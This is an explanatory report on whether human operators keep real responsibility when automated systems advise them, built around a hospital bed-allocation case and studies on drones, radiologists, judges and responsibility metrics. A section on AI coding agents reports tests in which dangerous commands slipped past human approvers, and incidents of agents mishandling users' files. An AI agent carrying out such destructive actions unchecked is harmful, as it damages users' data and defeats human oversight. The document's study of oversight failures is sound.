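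Under that principle, the hospital's program would leave the last bed empty if it could not assign the bed within its rules. This protects the nurse's authority only if the program also reports that it has stopped and why. Otherwise, the two patients keep waiting because nobody knows that a decision is needed.

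## What operators need in order to act on a warning

To act on a warning, an operator needs real options, enough time, the authority to refuse the system's proposal, and the skill to judge the case. Without these, the nurse may be unable to do anything useful about a warning from the bed program, even if it is clear and even-handed.

To act on a warning, an operator needs time, authority, skill and a real option, meaning one that would change what happens. For example, a nurse deciding which of two patients gets a bed has no real option if porters have already moved one of them into it, even if her screen still lets her choose. She lacks time if the warning arrives during a cardiac arrest and expires before the arrest is over. She lacks authority if the program accepts her refusal but her manager treats every refusal as a mistake. She lacks skill if she doesn't know what the program leaves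 out, or if she can only settle the case by acting on her first thought.

Options and authority belong to the causal condition for moral responsibility, skill belongs mainly to the epistemic condition, and time affects both. An operator needs all four. If a hospital gives a nurse full authority and good training but only two minutes, she still does not control the decision.

### A drone experiment on real options

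Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested what happens to people's sense of responsibility when a support system removes options. They analysed data from 274 adults recruited online. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound announced an emergency, such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose.

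A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. One group could select all six actions, and the others could select four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

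People with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had understood less about it. Having six options instead of two made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

The one-action group also saved more drones and decided faster, while the accuracy of the other three groups did not differ significantly. The improvement resulted from the experiment's design, because anyone who pressed the only working button in time was bound to succeed. If the AI had sometimes greyed out the right action, this group would have crashed the drone each time.

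Removing options improved performance only when no choice was left, which was also when people felt less responsible. The owner of such a system could therefore reduce crashes by leaving one button, but the person pressing it would only add delay. Keeping someone responsible for the flight requires at least two buttons and means accepting more crashes. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required when safety features take away the overseer's responsibility and the overseer adds little.

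Safety and responsibility conflict this sharply only because the AI was perfect. If a system makes mistakes, a person with real options can catch some of them, so both safety and responsibility may favour leaving those options open. In an ethical conflict such as the one over the last bed, there may be no single right answer, so designers cannot promise to leave the right button working.

Faas and colleagues measured felt responsibility, which can differ from actual responsibility. In the tenth and final emergency, nobody could save the drone, however many buttons worked, yet people with several options felt more responsible for the crash than people with one. Faas and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people feel responsible only when they have a meaningful choice, and they warn designers against "pseudo-choices", which give operators something to select but no way to prevent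 harm. But the final emergency suggests that a choice that made no difference was enough to make people feel responsible, at least after nine emergencies in which their choices had mattered. An owner could exploit this by giving the nurse two buttons that lead to the same ward.

The groups also had different experiences before the final crash. People with several options had probably crashed some drones through their own mistakes, whereas those with one button had succeeded whenever they pressed it in time. The one-button group may therefore have seen the final crash more as the system's failure. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the groups blamed the AI differently, so it cannot show whether people shifted blame to the machine. The participants were novices, and no real drone was at risk.

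*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported how people felt about the work. Those with one button felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six options. These gaps widened over the ten rounds. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions. Success may have made them feel more autonomous, though, since participants learned after every round whether they had saved the drone.

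### Moral buffers

An operator may have real options and still not feel that the decision is hers. Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the ethical side of their actions. She wrote mainly about weapons but extended the argument to medicine.

Her argument has two parts, the first of which concerns physical and emotional distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. According to Cummings, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% did when the person was elsewhere and out of contact. A screen can create similar distance by showing a patient as a row of figures. Cummings also criticises a missile-planning program whose help feature was a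 cheerful cartoon dog, because the dog made planning an attack feel more like a game.

Second, people start to treat the computer as the one who decides. Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend using it only for consultation. But if it is usually right, overworked staff may begin to follow it by default and feel that the computer, not they, ended a patient's life support.

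Cummings's evidence for moral buffers is indirect. Milgram studied obedience to a human authority, and the APACHE example is hypothetical. She also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, whose answers suggested that even people who know computers well hold the machines partly responsible for errors. The drone experiment supports her view that interface design can weaken people's sense of responsibility, but it did not vary how close people were to the consequences.

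Closeness does not always improve judgement either. The nurse may walk past the woman on her trolley several times a night and never see the man, who is still in the recovery room. Being close to only one patient could lead to the kind of reflex that Kavathatzopoulos calls heteronomous. It would be better to give her a quick way to speak to the staff looking after each patient.

Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people working in groups tend to take less responsibility for a task. This seems to conflict with Kavathatzopoulos's emphasis on group procedures, but a hospital can follow both by having its ethics committee discuss general policy and one named nurse or doctor decide each case.

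### Accepting automated output unchecked

People often accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this bias leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its advice when the advice is wrong. In the hospital, the nurse might assume that a placement without a warning involves no conflict, or follow a bad recommendation.

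In one experiment that Cummings describes, 39 of 40 people almost always followed incorrect automated instructions even though other instruments contradicted them. Professional experience only partly prevents this error. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

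| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so these figures do not show how often radiologists make such mistakes in a real clinic.

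*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones, so mild doubt was evidently not enough to make them refuse. The study suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. It also cites a contrasting experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgment.

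*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If the nurse reacts the same way, she will be more likely to correct small errors than the worst ones, where her check is needed most.

### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

AI coding agents write software and carry out actions such as deleting files, and many ask the user's permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

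Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

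Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Real users might take more care, although the testers knew someone was evaluating them.

Surveys of developers suggest the problem extends beyond one company's test. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was almost as high among developers who carefully checked the agent's code (61%) as among those who did not (67%). In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully.

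In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure people also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they do not show that awareness causes carelessness, but they give a hospital little reason to think that a lecture about automation bias would be enough.

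Approval requests can be too frequent or too uninformative for users to review properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions run automatically, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

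An operator's attention is therefore limited, much like her time. In the earlier example with 67 warnings, the nurse might be treating them as a formality by the fiftieth, as the testers seem to have done. The 39% rejection rate for plans is more encouraging because it suggests that people push back when requests are less frequent and ask for a decision they care about. However, they may also reject plans because of taste, so the rate does not prove that they examine plans more carefully.

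Anthropic's solution still leaves some decisions to people. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the program goes back to asking the user. The company also recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This division of work suits dangerous commands because a program can often tell that a command would destroy data. A hospital could stop asking the nurse to confirm routine placements and save her attention for cases like the two patients and the single bed.

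### What authority operators have in practice

An operator who notices a problem must also have the power to act on it. During the Iraq war, the Patriot missile system's operators had formal authority to veto its decisions, but only ten seconds to do so. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings reports that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training. The operators therefore had very little chance to use their authority well.

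In *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) compared the scientific literature with reports from companies that develop self-driving cars, and found that these companies disagree about how much authority a remote operator should have. The literature offers little guidance on who should be allowed to overrule a car because it deals mostly with trolley problems, which assume that the person deciding is free to act. The companies' reports describe policy, but they cannot show how a manager reacts when an operator stops a car in heavy traffic and turns out to have been wrong.

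*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a fictional self-driving taxi service whose remote operators may tell a car to wait, take another route or stop somewhere safe. A passenger gets out at an airport, the app fails to open the boot, and the taxi drives away with the suitcase containing his medication. The operator sees the taxi leaving but does not send it back because the car is in a highly regulated area. The company records the suitcase as lost property, and the passenger gets it back two days later. The operator had the information and a way to redirect the car, but nobody had given them clear permission to do so in a case like this.

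People who lack official authority sometimes take it in secret. Faas, Bergs and colleagues mention a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to influence those decisions. A nurse could do the same by entering a more serious diagnosis to get a patient a bed. She might be right that the patient needs it, but the hospital's records would then be false and nobody could examine her reasons.

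Judges are in a stronger position because the law gives them the decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Other studies in the review found that people frequently overrode such tools. People with real authority therefore do not always accept recommendations unchecked, although judges also have more time and training than many operators.

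People with authority can still make bad decisions. In the trial, judges who saw the recommendations made about as many mistakes in predicting who would reoffend as judges who did not. Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, but the review also raises the possibility that racial bias explains some departures from the algorithm's recommendations. A hospital that protects the nurse's right to refuse should therefore also ask for her reasons.

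A nurse should have to document her reasons whether she agrees or disagrees with the program. If only disagreement requires an explanation, a tired nurse can save herself work by agreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require reasons in both cases and check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

### Training in ethical competence

An operator with options, time and authority still has to use them well. Kavathatzopoulos's group at Uppsala University has worked on this for decades. *Ethical Competence for Decision Makers and Organizations* describes a project there, funded from 2007 to 2010, that set out to develop tests, training methods and decision tools such as a simulated world for practising ethical problems. The project treated ethical competence as independent of the values people hold.

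The group offers separate tools for individuals and organisations. According to Uppsala University's *About methods and tools*, the ECQ tests a person's ethical competence and has separate versions for business and politics. Organisations can use it for evaluation or recruitment. The ETHIX survey assesses the organisation itself, which matters because a well-trained nurse will achieve little in a hospital that punishes staff for asking questions. In ETHICK, a simulated world, players recreate ethical problems from their own lives and try out solutions without harming anyone. The page lists ETHICK as still in development, and *Can Micro World Simulations Assess and Stimulate Ethical Competence?* says the most critical task is to validate such simulations as a way to measure and train ethical competence.

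The Uppsala approach has produced some measurable results. In the early 1990s, managers at the drug company Kabi Pharmacia took a one-day course in which they practised autonomous thinking on real business problems instead of learning which answers were right. Afterwards they reasoned more autonomously on a test, and the change lasted at least a month. The test consisted of business conflicts on paper, so it measured how the managers reasoned when they knew that ethics was the subject, not what they decided at work.

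A larger trial in schools had a similar limitation. *Increasing Ethical Awareness* compared two ways of teaching ethics, with 524 students and 15 teachers. One group of teachers used a three-step method based partly on research into moral autonomy, while the others taught much as usual with some added guidelines. Students taught with the three-step method did better on a test 10 to 12 weeks after the teaching ended. With only 15 teachers, a few especially good ones could have affected the result. The students also did not face workplace pressures, such as having to allocate beds or answer the telephone.

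The 2026 framework by Prégent and Grinbaum comes from a European research project and aims at people who design or review AI systems. It trains four abilities:

1. noticing ethical issues in a system
2. matching them to standard requirements such as privacy or human oversight
3. choosing practical measures to address them
4. recognising when the requirements conflict and justifying a compromise.

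In a typical three-hour session, small groups study a realistic case, choose up to eight measures, and defend their choices to the other groups. The limit forces them to set priorities. Trainers tell them that there is no single correct solution.

Unlike the Uppsala project, this framework gives people a list of values to start from. The list can remind the designers of the bed program about fairness to people who are waiting, but it can also encourage them to tick boxes without thinking. Prégent and Grinbaum try to prevent this by making participants discuss and justify every choice. They noticed that beginners often jumped to extreme conclusions or followed the most experienced person in the group, which Kavathatzopoulos would call heteronomous thinking. Technical experts tended to focus on one technical problem and miss the rest.

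Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework in eleven pilot sessions with 432 participants, 250 of whom were engineering students at a single event. They did not measure what people learned, and they leave the effect on participants' later work to future research. None of the sessions was for operators who handle cases in real time, such as bed coordinators or remote drivers.

This research shows that training can change how people reason on a test for weeks afterwards, but not that it improves their decisions on the job. That makes training reasonable to try but not to rely on. Training in how the particular system fails may be just as important. The nurse needs to know that the program has no data on staffing, which she won't learn from a general ethics course. But the evidence for this kind of training is mixed, since Cummings cites one source that supports training against automation bias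 and one experiment that conflicts with it.

### When an operator lacks these things

It generally seems unfair to hold an operator responsible for the outcome of a particular decision if she lacked the options, time, authority or skill to prevent the harm. But lacking one of these does not always excuse her in the same way. If she had no option that could have changed the result, or no authority to choose it, the result was not up to her. Time and skill are matters of degree, so a nurse with four minutes instead of ten may still be responsible for ignoring something that takes ten seconds to read.

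An operator can also deprive herself of what she needs to act on a warning. A nurse who switches off a program's warnings to finish her paperwork cannot excuse herself by saying that she never saw one. Others may still share responsibility for such a choice. Developers often let agents act without asking because they would otherwise get more requests than they could handle, and whoever designed those requests could have foreseen that reaction.

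An operator who could not prevent the harm may still have had a duty to warn somebody. If the nurse has no time to compare the two patients, she may still be able to ask a colleague to call the duty doctor. If she can ask and doesn't, she is responsible for failing to ask, but not for the man's death.

Automation bias is a harder case, because the operator could have checked and did not. But people cannot simply decide to stay alert through hundreds of nearly identical requests, so a lapse differs from speeding, which is wrong even where everybody speeds because a driver can decide to stop. When almost nine in ten testers miss a dangerous command, one more miss is weak evidence that a particular person was unusually careless and much stronger evidence that the owner chose a safeguard that does not work.

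A critic could reply that operators who expect to be excused will stop trying, and there is some support for this worry. In a flight-simulation experiment that Cummings describes, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation errors and performed better overall. But a hospital can ask the nurse for her reasons every time and still blame her only when she had what she needed and failed to take reasonable care. Blaming her in other cases would make her a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

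The owner has to supply whatever is missing, and European law already requires some of this from organisations that use high-risk systems. For the bed program, the hospital would have to ensure that every button on the warning leads to a different result and that one of them calls for help. It would need to reduce the number of warnings and have somebody cover the nurse's other work while she deals with a real conflict. It should state in writing that she has the right to refuse, tell the wards about it, and judge each refusal by her reasons, even when the refusal turns out badly. Her training should include paid time to practise on cases where the program is wrong, with enough time to discuss them.

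Some hospitals will not be able to afford all this on every night shift. Those hospitals should stop asking the nurse to approve decisions she cannot really make. The program can instead apply the ethics committee's rule for the last bed and log the decision under the hospital's own name.

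## How to measure whether responsibility stays with people

A hospital that gives its nurse real options, time, authority and training still needs to know whether her judgement affects where patients go. It cannot tell from the program's log, which has her name beside every decision, including those she approved without reading.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, repeat an example from Horowitz and Scharre in which a weapon operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. A person takes part in every attack, but the operator knows only that the light is on, and a wire from the light to the weapon would have the same effect. Douer and Meyer see a similar danger in the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions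 based solely on automated processing. An institution can appear to comply by adding an employee who relies almost entirely on the program's output.

A useful measure would have to detect whether the nurse affected the outcome, understood the case, and regarded the decision as hers, and whether the result fits the moral reasons that matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people notice problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their mental load is, and whether the situation recovers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well. For example, a nurse who overrules a good program half the time is involved in the decisions but may be harming patients.

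### The operator's share of a decision

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents the most developed attempt to quantify a person's contribution. The model is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens.

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to be uncertain about. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten falls between them. To calculate its entropy, multiply the probability of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability, then add the results:

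0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Tails is rare but contributes most of the total, because a rare outcome is a bigger surprise.

Entropy can also be conditional. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y. Douer and Meyer define the human share of responsibility as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action. Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements the system collected, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selected. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the system's information and advice are known. In the model, only the person can be the source of this remaining uncertainty. A score of 0 means the system's contribution completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of it.

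If the system provides only a recommendation, Y, and the operator's choice, X, always takes effect, the score simplifies to H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose a version of the hospital's bed program recommends patient A in half of all conflicts and patient B in the other half. The nurse departs from each of the two recommendations 10% of the time. She gives the bed to A half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her choice nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, as with the coin. Her score is therefore about 0.47. If she departs in only 2% of cases, her score falls to about 0.14.

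| Recommendations the nurse departs from | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| All | 0 |

A nurse who ignores the program and tosses a coin departs from half its recommendations, so she gets the highest possible score without considering either patient. A nurse who always does the opposite of what the program recommends scores 0, because the recommendation still determines her choice. The score doesn't measure the moral quality of a nurse's choices, and Douer and Meyer present it only as a measure of causal responsibility.

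A low score is also ambiguous. A nurse who examines both patients and independently reaches the program's conclusion 98% of the time scores 0.14, the same as one who clicks "OK" 98% of the time out of habit.

The full formula creates a further problem for moral decisions because it counts the facts the system collected as part of the system's contribution. Suppose the program displays only each patient's risk of dying, with no recommendation, and the nurse always gives the bed to the patient at higher risk. Anyone who knows the figures can predict her choice, so she scores 0, even though the moral rule was entirely hers. The measure therefore can't distinguish a person who consistently applies her own principle from one who obeys the system.

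An older model that Douer and Meyer describe scores a person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's action to make the difference. If a transfer needs the nurse's approval, her refusal would have stopped it, so N is 0. Her score is therefore 1 even if she approves every recommendation without reading it, whereas ResQu gives her 0.

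The older model reflects the operator's power to stop a transfer, and ResQu reflects how she has used it. She had control by the common test, because she could have done otherwise. A low ResQu score should therefore not excuse her. If it did, operators could reduce their blame by paying less attention.

ResQu also assumes that the pattern of behaviour stays stable, which is doubtful for a nurse who learns, gets tired or gradually stops checking. It needs a lot of data too. In the earlier example, 20 of the program's 1,000 decisions involved an ethical conflict. A nurse who overrules 2% of recommendations would on average do so less than once in those 20 cases, which is far too rarely for a reliable estimate.

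Finally, the original model does not account for time. In its main example, a weapon that needs an operator's approval counts the same as one that an operator can only veto, because a person has the final word over both. A nurse who misses the chance to veto a transfer because she is helping with a cardiac arrest would count as having chosen it.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

In two laboratory experiments at Tel Aviv University, Douer and Meyer tested how well the model predicts what people do. In the first, 60 students acted as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. They decided whether a rectangle represented an intact or defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A light also turned red or green to show how a computer system had classified the item. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an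 intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

Douer and Meyer made the task hard for half the participants and easier for the rest by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Everyone worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. The table compares the ResQu score of a perfectly rational person with the score calculated from participants' choices. The last column gives participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they had contributed.

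| Participants' task | System's accuracy | Theoretical score | Measured score | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap appeared when people with the hard task had the better system. A rational person would have left nearly everything to the system, but these people contributed almost four times the predicted share because they overestimated their own ability. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light, so an organisation should not assume that a higher causal responsibility score is an improvement.

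The second experiment gave 30 students the hard task and two versions of the better system. One weighed mistakes as the participants did. The other was so cautious that it missed only 0.4% of defective items but wrongly flagged 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted that the human share would rise from 12% with the first version to 73% with the cautious one. The measured share rose from 43% to 85%, and felt contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2. People evidently took decisions back from the system when it weighed mistakes differently than they did, even though both versions were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones.

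Across the six combinations of people and systems, the measured averages correlated strongly with the theoretical ones (0.98) and the felt ones (0.94). But a strong correlation doesn't rule out a large error, such as the difference between 12% and 46%. Participants' sense of their contribution also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. An owner who praises the system to staff might therefore make them feel less responsible without changing what they do.

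Douer and Meyer call these ratings subjective responsibility, but the questions were about reliance on the system, not duty or blame. Participants also rated a separate statement that a person using the system remained responsible for the classifications. With the better system, participants who had the hard task rated this statement 4.3 on average, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The two scales may not be comparable, but the difference suggests that people can hold someone responsible for a decision even when that person contributed little to it.

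The participants were mostly engineering students, and every item had a right answer that they learned immediately. A nurse choosing between two patients has no clear right answer and no immediate feedback, so her measured contribution could differ from the model's prediction in ways that did not show up in the experiments.

### Judging a single decision

The dead man's family want to know about one night, not an average over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) addresses single events like this. It begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to one trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that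 turns out to be right.

One proposal measures the operator's share of the information behind a decision and, separately, how reasonable the decision was. In its worked example, an alarm implies a 72% chance of a real problem, but the operator's own observation implies only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives a chance of 8%. That is much closer to the operator's estimate than to the alarm's, so the operator's share of the information is 79%. The operator dismisses the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. The decision still gets the highest score for reasonableness, 1, because dismissing the alarm had by far the better expected result.

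This usefully separates a bad outcome from a bad decision, but the calculation requires a numerical value for every possible outcome. In the hospital, whoever decides how to weigh a nine-hour wait against a higher risk of death largely decides whether the nurse's choice was reasonable.

The score also depends on the units. It equals e raised to the power of the chosen option's expected value minus the best option's. If the nurse's choice is worse by 0.1, she scores about 0.90. Multiplying all the values by ten makes the difference 1 and lowers her score to 0.37, although the decision is the same.

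### Control, guidelines and values

Van der Waa and colleagues suggested a broader measure of meaningful human control alongside their triage experiment. It has three parts:

1. Experienced control is how far people feel in control of the system, according to questionnaires and interviews.
2. Compliance with ethical guidelines is how well the behaviour of the whole team, people and machines together, matches written rules such as a triage protocol.
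3. Compliance with moral values is how well that behaviour matches the person's own values, which researchers can assess by asking whether the person found it ethically appropriate.

All three parts concern the team, so a system can do well even if nobody intervenes while it runs. This makes them suitable for judging a program that follows the ethics committee's rule when the nurse is unavailable, even though that program would score 0 on ResQu.

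Each part has a weakness, though. The triage participants felt in control while deferring to what they wrongly believed was medical opinion. A program could follow every guideline without any human contribution, and guidelines often do not settle the hardest cases. People's later approval is also unreliable if the system has influenced the values they judge by. For example, a cadet who changed his answer after a robot's advice might sincerely approve of the new one.

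Van Diggelen and colleagues' chapter on military teams includes "moral ability" in a later list of measures. It covers whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. Measuring it would identify a nurse who feels in control but doesn't know that two of the ward's staff have gone home.

### Asking where responsibility was lost

A questionnaire score can show that an operator felt little responsibility, but not when or why she stopped feeling it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) proposes interview questions to find this out. The title refers to soldiers who commit crimes deliberately ("bad apples"), soldiers who can no longer make sound decisions ("mad apples"), and good soldiers whom the military "cooks" by putting them in situations where they can hardly act well.

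The questions extend the critical decision method, an established type of interview about how someone made decisions. They cover three subjects:

- responsibility, including when the operator felt responsible and how they worked out which person or system was responsible
- agency, including when they felt free to apply their own considerations
- capability, including whether they felt they had the necessary skills and knowledge.

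For each feeling, the interviewer asks what affected it and exactly when it disappeared. Devitt recommends combining the questions with existing tests of situational awareness, because an operator can feel capable while misunderstanding what is happening.

The nurse might answer that she felt free to choose until a countdown appeared, or until a consultant rang to ask why the bed was still empty. Either answer would give the hospital something specific to change. But she might be less candid if the interviewer worked for her employer and a patient had died, and she might not remember a busy night well. Devitt proposes the questions but does not test them.

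Devitt also argues that operators can feel too much responsibility or too little. Someone who feels none may stop caring about the consequences, while someone who takes on more than their role justifies may suffer lasting psychological harm. The drone experiment showed that people can feel responsible even for a crash they could not have prevented. A hospital should therefore not simply try to raise its nurses' ratings.

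### Newer measures

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to connect what people feel with what they do. They had 24 people use a partly automated car in a driving simulator. On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to correct it. After each trip, drivers rated their control, their responsibility and their understanding of the car from 1 to 10.

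Only one of fifteen predicted links between behaviour and ratings appeared. Drivers who had to fight the steering less felt that the car understood them better, although it was only following a fixed path. The study found no evidence that drivers who took over more often felt more responsible. Those who reacted more slowly reported more control, the opposite of the prediction. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions require larger corrections, which may feel more like control. With so many tests and so few drivers, the result could also be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to treat a feeling of control as evidence of good supervision.

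Another approach counts how often people take over when a system fails to recognize a moral decision. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a robot that passes moral decisions to a person but sometimes mistakes one for routine. They count a hit if the person notices and takes over, and a miss otherwise. A hospital could test its nurses with simulated moral conflicts that its software fails to flag. However, somebody has to decide beforehand which cases count as moral. The five experts in Verhagen and colleagues' focus group also stressed that the reasons behind a result matter, not only the result.

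Many measures of reliance on AI compare people's decisions with a correct answer, which an ethical conflict may not have. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists one that doesn't need a correct answer, the "switch fraction". It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their decision to match the system's.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores meaningful human control as a weighted average of five ratings, each from 0 to 1, for how well people can understand a system, predict it, override it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards. The paper acknowledges that it found no published basis for the weights. Averaging can also hide a complete failure in one area. With equal weights, a system that gives people no time to intervene could still score 0.8. Good records cannot make up for a lack of time to intervene, so the lowest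 of the five ratings would be more informative than the average.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose the hospital assesses one nurse after 100 conflicts in which the program recommended a patient, and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Result | What the hospital would miss by using it alone |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu score | 0.14, because she followed 98 recommendations | Whether she agreed after careful thought or clicked out of habit |
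| Felt control | 4.6 out of 5 | Whether she really influenced the outcomes |
| Compliance with guidelines | 96% | Whether the program would have done as well without her |
| Agreement with her values, asked afterwards | 95% | Whether the program's advice had changed her view |
| Interview | She felt free except when the emergency department was full | Influences that she did not notice or preferred not to mention |
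| Simulated conflicts that the program failed to flag | She caught 3 of 10 | Kinds of conflict that the testers did not think of |

The ResQu score and the simulated conflicts suggest that the nurse adds little, but they do not explain why. A manager who looked only at felt control, guidelines and values would instead conclude that the arrangement works well.

The hospital could ask her to record her own choice in another 100 conflicts before she sees the recommendation. If her first choice matches the program's in 97 of them, her low ResQu score mostly reflects genuine agreement. If it matches in only 70 and she still follows 98 recommendations, she has switched to the program's choice in 28 of 30 disagreements, a switch fraction of 93%. The hospital could then interview her about some of those 28 cases to help determine whether she had learned something new about the patients or simply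 given in.

Even this test may understate how much she defers on an ordinary night, because committing to a view first can make people more resistant to bad advice.

The results could also become misleading if managers turned them into targets. A nurse who needs a higher ResQu score can raise it by overruling the program at random, which would harm patients. The hospital should use the results to decide what to change in the program, the staffing or the training, and judge a nurse's conduct by her reasons in particular cases.
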